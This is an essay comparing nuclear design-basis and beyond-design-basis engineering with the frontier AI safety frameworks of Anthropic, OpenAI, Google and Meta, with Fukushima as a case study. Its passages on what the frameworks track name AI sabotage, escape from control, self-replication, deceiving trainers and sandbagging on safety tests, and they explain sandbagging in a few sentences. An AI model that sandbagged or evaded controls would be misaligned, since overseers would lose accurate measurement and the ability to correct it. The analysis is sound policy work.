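# How frontier AI capability thresholds should handle harms beyond the planned worst case

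## What a design basis is and how frontier AI safety frameworks work

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each ability requires. To write one, the developer has to decide how bad a harm to prepare for. For example, it might choose safeguards that would stop an amateur from using the model to make a known pathogen. A more skilled attacker could do more damage than the developer planned for, or the harm could be of a kind the developer didn't list.

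Nobody can build a reactor to survive every conceivable flood, so the designer chooses a flood to build for and accepts that a larger one is possible. A system's design basis is the set of conditions and events it must be designed to withstand, with stated limits on the damage. An event more severe than the design basis, or of a kind it left out, is a beyond-design-basis event. Nuclear regulators have written detailed rules about both. Whether AI developers should take on similar duties for harms beyond their own planned worst case is an open policy question, and the answer depends on how closely AI safety frameworks resemble design-basis engineering.

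### The design basis of a nuclear plant

The US definition of a design basis is in 10 CFR 50.2, the part of the federal code that defines terms for power reactors. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, quotes it in full. The regulation defines the design basis as information that identifies the functions each piece of the plant must perform and the values the designer has chosen as "reference bounds for design". These values may come from accepted engineering practice or from analysis of a postulated accident, which the designer assumes will happen in order to find out whether the plant can withstand it.

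The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines the design basis more broadly, as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, by established criteria, so that the facility can withstand them "without exceeding authorized limits". The definition includes the limits as well as the events, so a design-basis accident may break some equipment and release some radioactivity, as long as the damage stays within those limits.

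One of NEI's examples is the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor. Its function is to stay essentially leak-tight after an accident such as a break in a cooling pipe. The chosen value is the design pressure, which the structure must withstand, and the damage limit is the radiation dose that federal rules allow. If the structure can no longer withstand its design pressure, the containment is outside its design basis. Most of a plant's specifications don't work this way. The pipes in the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators also have a design pressure, but a pipe that can't withstand it puts the system outside its design basis only if the system can no longer remove enough heat from the core.

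To set these values, designers first choose which events to analyse. A plant could leak in thousands of ways, so they group accidents that would have similar effects and analyse the most demanding case in each group. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the agency's safety advisory group, describes this practice and says early designers chose the starting failures by rough estimates of their frequency, based on general industrial experience. Designers choose natural hazards using the site's history. Criterion 2 of *10 CFR 50 App A*, the American list of general design criteria, requires them to consider the most severe event on record for the site and its surroundings, and to add margin because the records are short and imprecise.

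The next step is a deterministic analysis, in which the analyst gives each key quantity a single value and treats it as certain, without asking how probable the whole sequence is. A conservative analysis uses unfavourable values wherever there is doubt. The analyst might assume that the pipe breaks while the reactor is at full power, and that one of the backup pumps then fails to start. A best-estimate analysis uses the most realistic values instead. The analyst then compares the result with the acceptance limits, such as those on peak pressure or on the dose at the site boundary. If the result is over the limit, the designer strengthens the structure or speeds up the valves and runs the analysis again.

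The duty to protect against a hazard extends only to the chosen severity. Section 53.415 of a newer US reactor rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal code), requires protection against floods, earthquakes and similar hazards "up to the design-basis external hazard levels". The section does not cover a flood above that level, though other rules may.

### Return periods

Engineers call the average number of times a year that an event exceeds a given size its exceedance frequency. The inverse is the return period. If floods go above a certain mark 0.001 times a year on average, the mark has a return period of 1,000 years. Despite the name, such floods don't come at regular intervals, so one could come next spring and another the year after.

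What an operator wants to know is the chance of at least one such flood during the life of the plant. Call the return period T. In any one year the chance of escaping the flood is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent of each other, the chance of escaping it for n years running is that figure multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one flood is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

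Take a plant that runs for 40 years behind defences good for the 1,000-year flood. The formula gives 1 − 0.999^40, which is about 3.9%, or one chance in 25. If the designer chooses the 10,000-year flood instead, the chance over the same 40 years drops to about 0.4%, one in 250. (When the answer is small, dividing n by T gets close enough: 40/1,000 is 4%.)

Now suppose that a country has 100 such plants, each built for the 10,000-year flood at its own site. Over 40 years they accumulate 4,000 site-years, so the regulator of the whole fleet faces a probability of 1 − 0.9999^4,000, or about 33%, that such a flood will happen at one or more sites. Each operator can still truthfully call the event remote at its own plant.

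That last figure holds only if the sites flood independently, but plants along the same coast share storms. Shared storms don't change the average number of exceedances across the fleet, 0.4 in 40 years, but they make them arrive in clusters. In the extreme case, where all 100 sites always flood together, the chance of any flood falls back to 0.4%, but a flood would hit all 100 plants at once. The formula also assumes that T is known, although nobody has 10,000 years of flood records.

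### Margin, cliff edges and defence in depth

A system with margin can withstand some events beyond its design basis. Margin is the distance between the load that the engineers designed for and the load at which the system fails. Suppose a town plans its sea wall for water 4 metres above the normal level and builds the crest at 5 metres, which gives it a metre of margin. Water at 4.9 metres is well beyond the design basis, but the wall still keeps it out of the town.

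At 5.1 metres, the sea pours over the crest, fills the low ground behind it and floods the pumps meant to drain the town. Water 20 centimetres lower would have done no damage. Engineers call this a cliff edge, a point where a small increase in load causes a large jump in damage. The IAEA describes the effect as an abrupt transition from one state of a facility to another after a small change in an input. A village on a gentle slope has no cliff edge, because each further 20 centimetres of water reaches only a few more gardens. The town and the village could have the same design basis but suffer very different damage in a flood that exceeds it.

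The two protections against unplanned events are margin and defence in depth. Defence in depth uses successive independent layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to disaster. In its 1996 report, the IAEA arranges a nuclear plant's layers in five levels, with each level acting if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means | Side of the design-basis line |
|---|---|---|---|
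| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation | Within |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance | Within |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures | Within |
| 4 | Control severe plant conditions and limit severe accidents | Complementary measures; accident management | Beyond |
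| 5 | Limit the radiological effects of large releases | Off-site emergency response | Beyond |

The design-basis line runs between Levels 3 and 4. Level 4 covers conditions that the original designers left out because they thought them very improbable, such as a severe flood or the loss of every redundant part of a safety system. The first three levels rely on conservative assumptions, while the last two rely more on best estimates. At Level 4, operators may improvise with whatever the plant has, including any source of fresh water that will cool the reactor. At Level 5, public authorities take over much of the work, including sheltering, evacuation and controls on food.

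Early practice had only the first three levels. Engineers added the others after research on severe accidents and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The 1996 report justifies the added levels on the grounds that nobody can rule out conditions worse than the design basis, whatever the designers do. It also warns operators against using Level 4 to excuse weak design at the earlier levels, since prevention is generally more effective and more predictable than managing an accident. Some later rules require designers to analyse in advance certain events beyond the design basis, called design extension conditions.

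Layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail separately. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, illustrate this with an accident in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation sequence. The accident disabled three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, because the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless. A single switch prevented the explosion. They argue that AI developers should adopt defence in depth because AI systems are also complex, damaging when they fail and exposed to threats that are hard to foresee.

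### The parts of a frontier safety framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty developers promised a framework at or after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and twelve of them had one by December 2025.

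Legislators have since made the promise a legal duty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that are not yet in force. The Illinois requirements to have a framework and undergo audits do not start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the European Union, developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by following a code of practice that includes a safety framework, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another route.

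The frameworks differ in vocabulary and detail, but most follow the same reasoning. They begin with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with a model, how, and how badly. METR found that the most common threat models involve AI that helps with biological weapons, AI that helps with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. Some developers also consider models that copy themselves between servers or deceive the people who train them.

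The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before this route to harm opened up. For biological weapons, the threshold might be the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known pathogen. A threshold of this sort usually describes an ability without specifying how many people would die if someone used it and the safeguards failed.

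The developer then runs evaluations to find out whether a given model has reached the threshold. For biology, these include questions written by specialists and uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much better novices do at a task with the model's help than without it. Evaluators have to try hard to bring out the model's full capabilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain a commitment to do this. Nine cover when or how often evaluations take place, typically during training, before release and after release.

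If the model has reached the threshold, or is close to it, a mitigation level applies, which is the set or standard of safeguards that the framework attaches to that threshold. Some of these safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. The others govern use. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, watch for suspicious accounts or limit who gets access. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on use, and eleven include security for the weights.

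At the end of the chain, managers judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's abilities, and then release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Nine of the twelve developers have set conditions for halting a release, and eight have set conditions for halting development.

The threat model corresponds roughly to the postulated accident in a nuclear plant, and the safeguards to the engineered safety features. The resemblance is weakest at the acceptance limit. A reactor designer compares a calculated dose with a regulatory limit, whereas most AI developers rely on a qualitative judgement that the remaining risk is low enough. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that combined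 the best practices of all its peers would score 54% on the study's scale, three times the median score.

A US nuclear operator sets out its design basis in a safety report that the regulator reviews before granting a licence, and later changes go through formal controls. AI developers write their own frameworks and can rewrite them quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

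## What worst case each AI framework plans for

Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers don't have to write down a design basis under that name, so readers have to infer from a safety framework's text what worst case it plans for. Four frameworks contain enough detail to attempt this: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, from April 2025; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1; and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's second version.

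OpenAI has begun to rewrite its framework. In August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that most of the framework dates from 2023. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still using version 2 in *Path to Astra*, which placed its model Astra at the framework's highest level for cyberattacks.

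### The trigger and the design basis

A capability threshold sets when safeguards take effect, so the worst case a framework plans for has to be found in the safeguards themselves. A river barrier works the same way. Its operators close the gates when an upstream gauge reaches 2 metres, but the gates can hold back 5 metres, and that limit determines what flood the town can survive.

A capability threshold is a level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards. The design basis is the threat model behind the threshold, because the developer designs the safeguards to handle that threat model.

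The developers' descriptions of their own methods fit this reading. Google starts from the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths. OpenAI has a table with separate columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk of severe harm and the safeguards. Anthropic has stopped listing specific controls for future models because it came to find the practice too rigid. It now prefers to describe the sort of argument about risk a developer should make, including "what sorts of actors it should address".

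The trigger and the design basis can also change separately. In May 2025, Anthropic removed certain attackers from those that one of its security standards had to withstand, without changing its capability thresholds. In July 2026, it reworded the threshold for AI that automates research, which had "proven difficult to operationalize", but the danger the threshold was meant to catch, a dramatic speed-up as AI improves itself, stayed the same.

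### The four frameworks side by side

Two of the companies use numbered scales for their safeguards. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and applies ASL-3 to models that could help with biological weapons. Google uses a five-level scale from the research institute RAND for the security of model weights, with each level meant to stop more capable thieves. Level 2 should stop professional but opportunistic hackers, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies. Google has added a "Level 2+", with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

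| Framework | Harm scenario | Assumed actor | Severity named | Mitigation attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical training | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | ASL-3 protections |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | At least ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
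| | Sabotage by a misaligned AI | The AI system | Irreversibly higher odds of a later global catastrophe | Published assessment of capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| | Automated research in key fields, including AI | Any user or thief, including states; insiders; the AI system | Threats to international security and the balance of power | Logs of all critical development work; alignment tests; outside review |
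| OpenAI | Known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic relevant background | More frequent terror attacks | "High" safeguards and security |
| | Novel biological threats | Experts, or a model connected to laboratory tools | Millions of deaths | "Critical": halt development until safeguards exist on paper |
| | Cyberattacks at much greater scale | Malicious users; a model that escapes its controls | Upset balance between attack and defence | "High" safeguards and security |
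| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Low- to medium-resourced actors | "Severe", with no figure | Security Level 2+; case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| | High-impact cyberattack | None named in the threshold | "Severe", with no figure | As above |
| | Mass manipulation | None named in the threshold | "Severe", with no figure | As above |
| | Full automation of AI research | Anyone with enough computing power, or AI systems | Possibly "catastrophic" | Security Level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
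| Meta | Known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons | Small cells of low or moderate skill | "Medium-impact" | Reduce risk to "moderate or lower" |
| | High-impact weapons, known or novel | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | "High-impact" | As above |
| | Cyberattack, fraud and scams | State and non-state actors | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | As above |
| | Loss of control over AI | The AI system | Left open | As above |

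The developers describe the attacker best for biological threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each have one entry for people of modest skill who want a known weapon and another for experts who want a new one. Google has no equivalent of the second. Its two thresholds for these weapons, the main one and a lower one for "significant but not severe" harm, both concern low- to medium-resourced actors, so its worst case does not include a well-funded team with its own specialists.

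When the danger is the AI system itself, the developers know much less about what form the harm would take. Meta plans for the failure of two means of control, the ability to understand a system before release and to oversee it while it runs. It doesn't try to list the disasters that could follow a loss of control, since many of them "may not be reasonably foreseeable". Of everything in the four frameworks, this approach comes closest to preparing for a harm without first knowing what it will be.

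### Testing the distinction on Anthropic's weapons thresholds

The design basis for Anthropic's known-weapons threshold is an opportunistic thief and a small group with basic training. A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering to make or obtain a dangerous weapon and use it. Anthropic then promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers), special access for trusted users, payments to people who find weaknesses, and security controls. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. It expects this to require precautions against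 opportunistic theft.

A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold when it can do the work of a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. A team that would otherwise have had to recruit one of these specialists could use the model to design, test and deploy a new agent. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Another footnote sets the harm at the level of COVID-19 or worse. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

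The threshold therefore describes a stronger attacker and a worse outcome, and the recommendations for the industry are correspondingly stricter. Under them, even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to get past the model's safeguards reliably, and the weights should have security roughly at RAND's Level 4. Anthropic commits itself to a smaller increase. It promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, and it will tell policymakers what it learns about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. A model could thus cross the higher threshold while the minimum strength of the promised safeguards stayed at the level Anthropic first chose with less capable people in mind.

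The policy allows Anthropic to build something stronger. Anthropic declines to promise the industry-wide standard on its own, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Earlier editions went further. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

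Anthropic has also reworded its upper threshold to follow its threat model. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. The current text refers instead to a well-funded team, and Anthropic says a May 2026 revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

### The design basis threat in nuclear security

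Floods and earthquakes are an imperfect comparison for most of these scenarios because attackers look for the weakest point and come back with better tools after a failed attempt. Attackers also leave no long record from which to estimate a return period. US nuclear security has dealt with this problem for decades by specifying what kind of attacker to plan for instead of how often attacks will occur.

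The regulation 10 CFR 73.1 defines the "design basis threat". For sabotage of a reactor, it describes a determined and violent assault by well-trained people, some perhaps with military skills, who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack as one group through one entrance or as several groups through many. They have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and they may have inside help, either active (an employee who disables an alarm) or passive (one who only supplies information). The regulation separately lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyberattack. A second specification covers the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon.

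The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tells plant operators how many attackers to plan for and the details of their equipment, but keeps this information secret from the public. Operators must show that their guards can defend against such an attack, and the NRC stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

The design basis threat also has an upper limit. The NRC left out attack by aircraft when it revised the specification in 2007, reasoning that active defence against aircraft is a job for the armed forces and the aviation authorities, and that only so much can reasonably be expected of a private guard force. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, says operators don't have to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States. The limit therefore partly reflects a division of labour, in which the state is responsible for the attackers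 that a company can't handle.

RAND's security levels are a similar tool for AI, because each level is defined by the attacker that the defences should stop. Google uses them this way when it explains its choices. It considers Level 2+ enough for the biological weapons threshold because the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be skilled thieves. That reasoning holds if the people who use the model must steal it themselves, but a more capable group could steal the weights and sell or publish them.

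Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model for cyberattacks, but it settles on Level 2+ security because it expects automated defences and changes in society to reduce the harm from a theft, and because it thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It therefore leaves a known attacker outside the design basis because of the burden of defending against it, as the NRC does when it asks what a guard force can reasonably be expected to face. Unlike the NRC, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot assign stronger attackers to a public authority that has a duty to stop them, although OpenAI promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness and Anthropic promises to advise policymakers on early detection.

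### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

The nuclear specification covers insiders both as helpers and as threats in their own right. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic instead narrowed the insider threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4.

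Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level comes from many people having access to an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft, and the company judged that the few employees able to steal the weights don't change the risk much. The other threshold then tied to ASL-3 concerned AI that does AI research. There, the company expected the harm to come from sabotage by the AI inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal anything.

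This is how a designer ought to argue about a design basis, by starting with the harm, asking who could cause it, and writing down who is left out. The weak step is inferring that the risk is small because there are few insiders. A nuclear plant also has few employees who could disable its safety systems, but the NRC counts them anyway because one person with access can do what an armed group outside the fence might fail to do. A single employee who copied the weights and put them on the internet would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the situation that worried Anthropic. The company could not recall the weights once they were published, whereas it could patch a jailbreak once it found one.

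The exclusion therefore depends on insider theft being much less likely than a lasting universal jailbreak. That may be true, but Anthropic's note on the change gives no estimate of either likelihood.

In April 2026, Google raised its recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to Level 2+ specifically to cover insiders and non-state groups. Possible measures include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks. Google is less concerned about employees who misuse a model without stealing it, a risk it thinks its ordinary controls already handle.

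Anthropic's framework includes insiders again at a higher level. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff. It therefore leaves insiders out of the worst case at only one mitigation level. The protection of models at that level depends on this judgement being right.

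### Severity has a floor and no ceiling

The severity figures in AI frameworks set a minimum, unlike the dose limit in a nuclear design basis, which sets a maximum. OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk has to be at least this bad to come under the framework, which sets no upper limit. An attack that killed 5,000 people and a pandemic that killed 50 million, 10,000 times as many, would both count as severe harm.

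California's SB 53, which created the duty to publish a framework, sets a much lower minimum level of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

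If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the legal floor for casualties is about one-fortieth of OpenAI's. An incident that killed 500 people could be catastrophic under California law but fall short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for even larger harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It declines to adopt the statutory figures in its policy and addresses them in separate compliance documents. Google and Meta do not quantify "severe" or "catastrophic" in their thresholds.

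| Source | Term | Lowest harm that counts | Highest harm planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None stated |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated |
| Anthropic | Harm from novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 | None stated |

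Setting a minimum severity of harm is a reasonable way to decide which risks deserve attention. OpenAI defends its high minimum on the grounds that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. The lack of a maximum matters less for some safeguards than for others. For example, a filter that stops a novice from getting help with a pathogen stops small and large outbreaks alike, so nobody has to estimate the death toll in advance.

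That defence gets weaker when the greater harm comes from a more capable attacker, because that attacker is also better at getting round the filter. Anthropic assumes this link between harm and capability in its two weapons thresholds, where the well-funded team is the one that could cause another COVID-19. For a risk of that kind, a developer has to decide how severe a case and how strong an attacker its safeguards must withstand before it can tell whether they are strong enough.

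### What the frameworks leave out

Before a risk gets a threshold it has to get onto the developer's list. OpenAI will give a capability its closest attention, as a "tracked category", only if the risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
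- *Severe:* the harm could reach the floor of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new:* the same outcome, at that scale and cost and by that kind of actor, was not possible with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Meta uses four of the five tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's earlier framework. Meta has no separate test of measurability, but it asks for a threat scenario that its staff can simulate, which is nearly equivalent.

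Plausibility and measurability, as OpenAI defines them, depend on how much the analysts know, while severity, novelty and speed are features of the harm itself. A danger can therefore fail the plausibility and measurability tests either because it isn't real or because nobody has yet worked out how it would happen. Nuclear designers left events out of the design basis because they thought them too improbable, but an AI developer that applies these criteria can leave out a risk without judging how probable it is.

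Mass manipulation shows how much the choice of criteria matters. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category for persuasion, but *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that version 2 no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. It says this harm would develop more slowly than others and that society has ways to defend itself, which it treats as a reason to avoid very costly security. Under OpenAI's last criterion, a harm that is slow and reparable isn't tracked at all.

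In the 2023 version, OpenAI also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified, and to analyse and track them as they emerged. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, instead highlights "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Under version 2, OpenAI reviews its list of risks periodically or when it learns something significant, which is a weaker promise than to keep searching for new ones.

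Outside reviews of the result were mixed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the danger from misaligned models inside the company. It also complained that the document commits OpenAI to little, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised the narrower scope. The objection to requiring that a risk be measurable is that how well a risk can be tested for doesn't show how serious it is, and that the requirement gives a developer no reason to hurry to develop the tests it lacks.

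There are also good reasons to limit a framework to risks that can be tested for. A threshold triggers safeguards only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. If a company promised to act on risks it could not detect, outsiders could never show that it had broken its promise, and its own staff would have nothing to test. Meta similarly defends its criteria as a way to keep its framework implementable and its decisions based on evidence. A long list of vague dangers could also draw people and money away from guarding against biological weapons, where the route to harm is clear and tests exist.

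OpenAI has a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and it gives a possible response to each. The list includes long-range autonomy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, its ability to undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

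Sandbagging is also on the list, and it is the hardest case for the measurability criterion. A model sandbags when it does worse on a safety test than it would in real use, so the tests understate every other danger listed. The better a model is at sandbagging, the harder the sandbagging is to measure, and the less likely it is to meet the criterion. OpenAI sensibly proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes the behaviour or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Nuclear designers make the same kind of assumption when they lack data.

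Developers differ in how they treat a risk that is on neither list. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's thresholds, because such a model shouldn't have the capabilities that the severe scenarios require. This reasoning covers only the scenarios that Google has described, though the company promises to keep looking for others.

Meta admits in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario and that "unknown unknowns" are always possible. Of the four, only Meta connects this admission to a threshold. A model can reach Meta's Critical level by introducing "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound" that Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment. Development may then continue only once Meta has completed its risk assessments and validated its safeguards. Under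 this clause, a lack of measurement counts against the model, whereas under OpenAI's criteria it keeps a risk off the main list. But somebody at Meta has to notice the new risk before the clause can apply, and the executives who assign the risk level also approve the release.

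## How engineers came to underestimate the worst case

AI developers first published planned worst cases in 2023, so there is little evidence yet of how often such plans fall short. Nuclear plants and flood defences have a longer history, and official inquiries have documented several events that exceeded their design basis. These inquiries point to five causes of underestimation: short historical records, events treated as independent, failure to act on new evidence, single causes that disabled several defences, and incentives not to revise an established design value.

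### Short records: Fukushima's 3-metre tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan sent a tsunami into Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors that belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The design basis in the plant's licence was a tsunami of 3.1 metres. According to a technical volume of IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the wave that arrived was 13.1 metres high, and the water on the site reached as much as 15.5 metres. (These heights start from a local harbour datum about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.)

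Three reactor cores melted. NAIIC, the investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament, counted about 150,000 evacuees. It estimated that as much as 1,800 square kilometres of land was contaminated enough to give a radiation dose of at least 5 millisieverts a year, roughly twice what people receive from natural sources.

The 3.1-metre figure came from a single tsunami. In 1960 an earthquake in Chile sent waves across the Pacific, and the sea rose to that height at Onahama Port, 50 kilometres south of the future plant. TEPCO's site was a bluff 30 to 35 metres above the sea, and the company dug away more than 20 metres of it. A lower plant needs less power to lift its cooling water, and the digging also reached firm ground for the foundations. TEPCO put the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4 metres, heights that looked safe against a 3.1-metre tsunami.

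Engineers in the 1960s knew that the historical record might not contain the worst case. The usual international practice was to take the largest earthquake on record, make it somewhat larger, and assume that it struck at the closest point to the site. The IAEA found that the designers of Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima relied mainly on regional history and left out this extra step. They also didn't use evidence from similar coasts, such as the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960 and the magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964. Both happened on the same ring of plate boundaries as the Japan Trench, the undersea fault zone off Fukushima. The records showed no great earthquake in the stretch of the trench facing the plant, and the designers took this as a sign that none would come.

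The historical earthquakes used to check the site went back only to 1611, about 400 years. If the plant should withstand an event that happens on average once in 10,000 years, the chance that 400 years of records include one is about 4% (1 − 0.9999^400). Finding none in those records is therefore very little evidence about whether such an event can happen.

Building exactly to the largest event on record is risky even when the record is accurate. If conditions stay the same and the years are independent, every year is equally likely to contain the largest event. If a plant runs for 40 years after a 400-year record, the chance that the largest event of all 440 years comes during the plant's life is 40/440, or one in 11. This result doesn't depend on how the sizes of events are distributed.

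### New evidence that nobody acted on

TEPCO recalculated the tsunami several times before 2011. Every result was higher than the value in the licence.

| Year | Tsunami height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | Adopted as the design value |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Standard Japanese method | Raised the pumps |
| 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m at the reactors; up to 15.7 m at the southern end of the site | Magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | Sought further study |
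| 2008–2009 | 8.7–9.2 m at the reactors | Model of a tsunami in the year 869 | Sought further study |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | Standard method, with newer seabed and tide data | Raised the pumps |
| 2011 | 13.1 m; flooding up to 15.5 m | Observed | |

TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities used the standard method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE). It supplies a fixed list of places where an earthquake could cause a tsunami, and the analyst varies the position, depth and angle of each fault. TEPCO ran 145 simulations in 2002, but none put an earthquake in the stretch of trench facing the plant. The list was based on historical earthquakes and there were none in that stretch, so running more simulations wouldn't have helped.

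In the same year, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion proposed that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench. TEPCO applied this assumption in 2008, using the wave source of an 1896 earthquake further north, and got the figure of 15.7 metres.

That figure applied to the southern end of the site and was not an exact forecast of the 2011 wave. In front of the reactors, the calculation gave 8.4 to 10.2 metres, about 3 to 5 metres lower than the actual tsunami. The real earthquake also released about 11 times as much energy as the one TEPCO had modelled, and several trains of waves reached the plant almost in step and reinforced one another. This reinforcement didn't happen at Fukushima Daini, 10 kilometres away, where the tsunami was 9.1 metres high. But the 2008 calculation showed water several metres above the pumps and flooding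 on the ground where the main buildings stood.

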